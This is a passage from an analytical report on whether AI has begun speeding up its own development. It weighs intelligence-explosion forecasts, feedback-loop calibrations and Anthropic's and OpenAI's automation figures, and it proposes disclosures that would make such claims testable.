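Here r is the return and p, which has a median of 0.3, is the effect of extra parallel labour on the pace of progress. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. The return falls as software approaches the limit of what any algorithm could achieve, which ends the acceleration.

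The next table applies the rule to the first year after full automation. It uses an initial speedup of 8 and median values for everything except the starting return. Before automation, software doubles every three months.

| Return at the start | Doublings in the first year | Years this would take at the earlier pace | Fastest pace reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 1.9 | 8×, at the start |
| 0.8 | 15 | 3.9 | 8×, at the start |
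| 1.2 | 26 | 6.5 | 9.3×, after about three months |

At a return of 0.8, the loop can't sustain itself, but the developer still makes almost four years of software progress in one year. At 1.2, the loop accelerates, but its fastest pace is only slightly above the initial eightfold jump. The higher return helps in that year mainly because the initial speedup lasts longer.

Davidson and Houlden's full simulation gives about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of overall AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. When they allowed for the time needed to retrain models, the chances changed by only one or two percentage points.

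The longer forecasts depend on how far software is from its limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate that distance at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, based partly on a rough comparison with how much computation a human brain does over 30 years of learning, but they consider it massively uncertain. Their model also leaves out pauses for safety checks, and it assumes that labour can make up for a shortage of experiments more easily than some earlier estimates suggest.

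Davidson and Houlden see their forecast as intermediate. Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion could last from seconds to years, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-driven one would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

The forecast is compatible with the calibration of 0.56. Davidson and Houlden count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, because better models are worth more than additional copies. In the terms Cunningham and colleagues use, Davidson and Houlden's medians are therefore a return of 1.2 and a 1% rise in research effort for every 1% gain in efficiency. The calibration has a return of 1 and a 0.56% rise in research effort. The two differ mostly in how strongly research effort responds to efficiency gains, and full automation would change that response.

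### Why the loop may be getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the 9% to stay constant. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The recent figure may also be higher than the average over 16 points. If productivity had risen only 1.5-fold over the first eight points and reached fourfold by the end of the second eight, the loop's strength in the second half would have been 0.80.

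Benjamin Jones's model of research helps explain when this happens. The response to better machines rises when they take over new kinds of tasks, not when they only get better at their old ones. An AI model that gains the ability to choose good experiments would strengthen the loop more than one that writes the same code faster. There is some evidence of progress on such decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

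The 0.56 also leaves out feedback through cheaper inference. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat inference efficiency as a second field of research, whose improvements let developers run more agents. If both fields have a return of 1 and respond to effort in the same way, the combined strength is 0.56/(1 − agents' share of research spending). A 10% share gives 0.63, a 30% share gives 0.80, and a 44% share brings the loop to the threshold. METR's speedrun experiment suggests this extra feedback is weak today, since the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

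Feedback through revenue spent on training compute would add about 0.5 by the earlier estimate, raising the total from 0.56 to just above 1. That total is probably too high, because both estimates are generous. But it means the finding of no self-sustaining acceleration applies only while compute is held fixed.

Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. METR's 2026 note says that the evidence for bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

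### What developers could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask developers for data on each part of the condition.

| Part of the condition | Data that would help |
|---|---|
| Return to research | Training compute of models since 2024, spending on each research input, and prices of those inputs |
| Response of research effort | Share of technical advances that AI produces, and controlled trials of newer models |
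| Response of capability | Efficiency gains measured in training runs of several sizes |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers publish their own price index along with total spending, because chips get cheaper while salaries don't, so the same budget buys a different amount of research each year. They would also like staff numbers divided into researchers and engineers, since total headcount is a poor measure of research labour. To see where AI agents still fall short, they propose interviewing staff and comparing people, agents and mixed teams on real training problems at equal cost.

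A controlled trial could measure the weakest input directly. A developer could randomly assign research teams an older or newer model and compare their progress. If the models were only one ECI point apart, the effect would be too small to measure reliably. If they were ten points apart, teams with the newer model would have to do about 4.7 times as much effective research as the others to put the loop above the threshold at a return of 1.

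## Reading developers' claims that recursive self-improvement has begun

AI developers publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and some of their leaders say recursive self-improvement has started. Most of the figures measure work inside the company. They support a claim of acceleration only if AI's work is making the company's models improve faster.

### What the companies have claimed

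Anthropic has used the term "recursive self-improvement" in more than one sense. In June 2026, it reserved the term for full automation and wrote, "We are not there yet." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written earlier that year that the feedback loop "is gathering steam month by month", and in a September essay he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". These statements are compatible if Amodei meant any contribution of AI to AI research. He probably didn't mean full automation, because Anthropic reported days after the essay that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area of research it had measured.

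OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post treats "full RSI" as still to come. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that the post never spells out the abbreviation and called RSI the company's "new AGI", after the older goal of artificial general intelligence.

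The table lists these claims and two others. The August entry comes from an Anthropic risk report described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The October entry comes from METR, which examined Anthropic from the inside for three months. The educational website Globaia summarises METR's result.

| Date (2026) | Claim | Evidence | Who measured it | Definition it fits |
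|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Amodei: the loop "is gathering steam" | His own observation | Nobody | Any feedback |
| June | Anthropic: "We are not there yet" | Code, a staff poll, tests of Claude | Anthropic | Any feedback, though Anthropic defines the term as full automation |
| August | Anthropic: research is significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast | Internal assessment | Anthropic | Any feedback |
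| 6 September | OpenAI: it has an "automated research intern" | Agents' use and success | OpenAI | Any feedback |
| 12 September | Amodei: it "is starting to happen" | His own judgement | Nobody | Any feedback |
| 17 September | Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development | Internal work records | Anthropic | Any feedback |
| October | METR: "~2× pace of progress" on well-specified tasks | Internal data, unreleased models' scores, interviews | METR | None without knowing the cause |

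AlphaEvolve's kernel already met the broadest definition in 2025 with a 1% saving, so meeting it again is not much of a milestone. Nothing in the table meets Nathan Lambert's stricter definition, which requires faster-than-exponential growth.

### Code, self-estimates and research decisions

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This could mean that Claude replaced four fifths of the code engineers would have written themselves, or that engineers write as much as before and Claude adds four lines for each of theirs. Each line also counts equally in this figure, whether it does routine clean-up or changes how a model learns.

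Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article, the baseline is 2021 to 2025. These baselines differ because output began to rise in 2025. If engineers merged twice as much code that year as in each of the previous four, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality.

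If each engineer now produces eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024, but engineers are probably not typing more than they used to. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated code and that its count misses some of what Claude writes. Claude's share is therefore probably higher than 80%, and Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

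The staff poll comes closer to measuring research productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. But respondents had to estimate their output without AI when many of them no longer worked that way, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic also asked only about each person's output, so the poll doesn't show whether the experiments they planned had to wait for chips.

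Some of Claude's extra work saves less time than it seems. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents the fixes as work nobody would otherwise have done, so they didn't save the company four years of labour. Their value to research depends on how much the errors had been slowing people down.

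Anthropic's evidence on research judgement also needs correcting for how the cases were selected. A judge, another Claude model, preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's in 64% of cases, but Anthropic had picked those 129 moments because the researcher had gone off course. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of moment, it would prefer them about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 is more informative than either score alone, because Anthropic tested successive models on the same selected moments.

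### What it means for Claude to lead 26% of the work

The 26% is Anthropic's most widely reported figure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind it. Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

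Claude reached AL4 for under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so Claude's most common role was still to collaborate. News coverage sometimes used the stronger word "drives", as in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Driving research suggests choosing its direction, but at AL4 a person can still choose every task.

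The index measures how people and Claude divide the work, not how much research gets done. For example, people might complete 74 tasks a month without AI, and Claude might then take on 26 minor tasks that nobody had time for. Claude would lead 26% of the work, but people would still do as much as before and the important projects would advance no faster.

If Claude instead removes 26% of the human time that the original projects need, and human time is the only constraint, the projects go at most 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law (1/0.74). Claude's help at AL3 would increase that figure, and the time people spend supervising Claude would reduce it.

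Anthropic rated the work from Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk. A rating model that always overstates Claude's role by the same amount would still show the correct trend. But agents document their work more fully than people do, so the records may have changed as Claude did more of the work.

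A low share wouldn't prove that Claude can't do the rest. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, and they point out that companies may keep employing people anyway. The index measures what Anthropic has chosen to hand over to Claude, which depends on trust, habit and safety rules as well as ability.

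The number of agents also does not measure research labour. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, but several agents may share a task that one person would do, and some may be repeating one another's work.

### OpenAI's research intern

Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's post as unusually detailed. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Runtime is a strange measure of contribution, though, because an agent that takes twice as long on the same task counts twice as much.

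The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures help estimate what developers spend on agents, which the economists need for their calibration. But the heaviest users could account for most of the total, and OpenAI doesn't give their average. OpenAI's own cost per token may also be well below what it charges customers.

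Agents still depend on people to succeed. In the six months before the post, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. If agents fail more often on work that is hard to judge, the published success rates are too high.

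Very little of the text agents write is high-level planning. This is weak evidence about their influence, since a one-line recommendation can matter more than a thousand lines of code. But OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The best evidence that agents save researchers time may be that researchers ask colleagues for help less often. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments were in trouble. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human help channel where posts rose to make up for the decline. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had more compute, so that increase is harder to attribute to agents.

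### From more work to faster progress

Anthropic's August risk report is the most relevant of the company's statements because it compares research with AI to research without it. According to Benzinga, the report concludes that AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The growth model from the previous section resolves the apparent contradiction between this and the fourfold gain in the staff poll. The table again assumes that staff account for a third of research inputs and that the exponent on effort is 0.6.

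| Gain in staff productivity | Gain in research effort | Gain in pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.26× | 1.15× |
| 4× | 1.59× | 1.32× |
| 8× | 2.00× | 1.52× |
| 32× | 3.17× | 2.00× |

On these assumptions, staff would have to become 32 times as productive to double the pace of progress. The exponent is uncertain, and the table holds compute constant, so 32 is only an illustration. If labour could easily replace experiments, a much smaller gain would be enough. Still, a developer can truthfully report large productivity gains even if its models are improving only a little faster.

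Both companies describe bottlenecks. At Anthropic, staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it, and they have many more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It also says compute may become a more important constraint.

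A safety restriction at OpenAI shows why activity is a poor guide to progress. On 7 August, the company limited where researchers could run Astra, then an unreleased model. Over the next week, the compute that certain reinforcement-learning jobs used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, so the total fell by only about 2%. Tracking only total research compute would have hidden the drop in work on the restricted models.

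Readers could also make the opposite error and assume that a slow effect on progress so far guarantees a slow effect later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single human task, such as setting research direction, could hold back a process that AI has otherwise automated. Automating that last task could make progress much faster while barely changing the measured share of automation.

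### Whether models are improving faster

The frontier's ECI score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, depending on the starting month. Both estimates cover periods that began before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code and Claude wrote only a small percentage of the company's merged code. Code per engineer there has since risen eightfold, but the yearly gain in the frontier's ECI score has shown no comparable increase.

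AI may have contributed even though the pace stayed steady, because improvements may have become harder to find and AI may have made up the difference. But developers also added a great deal of compute and staff in those years. If AI had multiplied the effect of both several times over, progress should eventually have sped up.

Output measures lag behind research, so a speedup could take a long time to show up in them. Suppose a developer doubles its pace of software research in January, and software accounts for half of the frontier's usual gain of 14 points a year. Progress should rise to 21 points a year, but the first model to benefit might not appear until July. By the following January, the frontier would be only 3.5 points above its old trend. The 90% confidence interval for a single model can be almost six points wide, so outsiders might still be unsure that anything had changed.

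Anthropic cites a different trend as evidence that progress is already accelerating. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In Anthropic's examples, it was four minutes for a model from March 2024, about an hour and a half for one from a year later, and 12 hours for one from a year after that.

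Those examples don't show growth speeding up, since the first year brought about four and a half doublings and the second brought three. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown. The switch to faster growth also came before AI agents wrote most of the code. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour result, slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, well within the margin of error, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

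Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is a better candidate for a real acceleration. Todd estimates that it could do six-hour tasks 80% of the time, which would be about six months of progress in one release. He inferred this from Anthropic's version of the ECI because the expected task length at a 50% success rate was about 40 hours, which is longer than METR's longest task, at 30 hours.

The internal index is hard for outsiders to interpret. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that Anthropic scores about 300 models on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that few results link the index to Epoch AI's public scale. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used Claude Opus to convert the Mythos score to the public scale and got a less impressive jump, but a conversion that relied on a language model needs checking too.

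Even if the jump was real, AI doing research may not have caused it. Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a new class of models larger than Opus, and a larger model can raise the score once without changing the pace of later gains. Anthropic credited the upward bend in its index to advances by human researchers.

METR's October result comes closest to an independent measurement of speed, but the doubled pace could come from more chips, more staff, better AI or all three. The result also concerns well-specified tasks, where an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities would appear first. It therefore doesn't conflict with Anthropic's August statement, which was about how much of the speedup AI causes.

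### Commercial interests and the developers' replies

A company raising money benefits if investors believe its models will soon improve themselves. That is a good reason to check its figures, but it doesn't make them wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both published caveats that weaken their headline claims, and some of the same data would be useful to competitors.

Developers can also have an incentive to understate progress, since they may want a risk report to show that their models are not close to automating research. Anthropic reached that conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models in its February 2026 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had counted one respondent's unanswered question as a negative response. In a survey that small, one answer changes the result by more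 than six percentage points.

METR (2026) wrote in its review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion given only the original evidence. It recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and other kinds of evidence. It also objected that the argument overlooked a large acceleration before full automation. The later poll of 130 people had a much larger sample but did not add a different kind of evidence.

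Anthropic has replied to the objection that people still make the most important decisions. It argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people who spend all their time setting direction can steer much more work, which "still implies compounding acceleration". The claim that they can steer more work is convincing, but compounding acceleration doesn't follow without a further assumption. If setting direction takes 5% of the work and Claude does the rest instantly, research becomes at most 20 times as fast and then stays at that speed. For progress to keep accelerating, each new model would have to reduce the remaining 5% or make every hour of direction more productive.

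Anthropic's more ambitious reply is that models' judgement may improve, as other skills they once lacked have. Its results on research decisions partly support this, since newer models do better at moments when researchers went wrong. The 20% result at moments when researchers chose well suggests that the models' judgement still needs to improve.

### Disclosures that would make the claims testable

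*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. OpenAI now argues that governments should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would help only if it covered results as well as activity.

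Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, some of them for safety and human oversight. The table shows six that bear on acceleration.

| Disclosure | What it could show | Main weakness | How feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Whether methods are improving faster | Doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes | Moderate to high |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether AI improves research work | Expensive, and results depend on the tasks and people | Moderate |
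| Compute by purpose | Whether internal agents are growing faster than customer use | Companies may sort the same work differently | Moderate to high |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Larger training runs also raise it | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether directing and reviewing AI has replaced other work | Doesn't measure the quality of the work | Moderate |
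| AI's part in major decisions | Whether people still set the direction | Subjective, and reveals company strategy | Low to moderate |

No single row is enough to support the claim. If agents take a growing share of compute and researchers spend most of their time reviewing AI's work, AI is doing more of the research. If the compute needed for a fixed score then starts to fall faster, and growth in staff and chips can't explain the change, AI has probably sped up progress. A trial in which some teams work without the newest model would make the cause clearer. Headcount is a poor substitute for this evidence, because a company may hire more people while AI makes each of them more valuable.

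Developers could also state in advance what result would count as evidence for such a claim. Chan and colleagues quote two existing thresholds. The one in a version of Anthropic's safety policy is compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is a model as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Output data can test Anthropic's threshold because it concerns the speed of progress. A developer could meet OpenAI's threshold without any visible acceleration if the assistants' work has to wait for experiments.

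Anthropic has published more since Chan and colleagues made their proposals, including some data on compute by purpose. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute, and about 12% of the compute used by AI agents. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that other developers could reproduce the automation index and have third parties validate it. Validators would need the underlying work records, because a summary score can't show whether the rating model treated a trivial fix the same as a new training method.

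Outside access to such records has a precedent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including trends in the pace of progress. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'.

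For the most sensitive figures, such as how much compute a company uses for each purpose, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals would protect each company's plans and could still reveal a general shift towards AI research labour, but checking one company's claim would require someone with access to that company's data.
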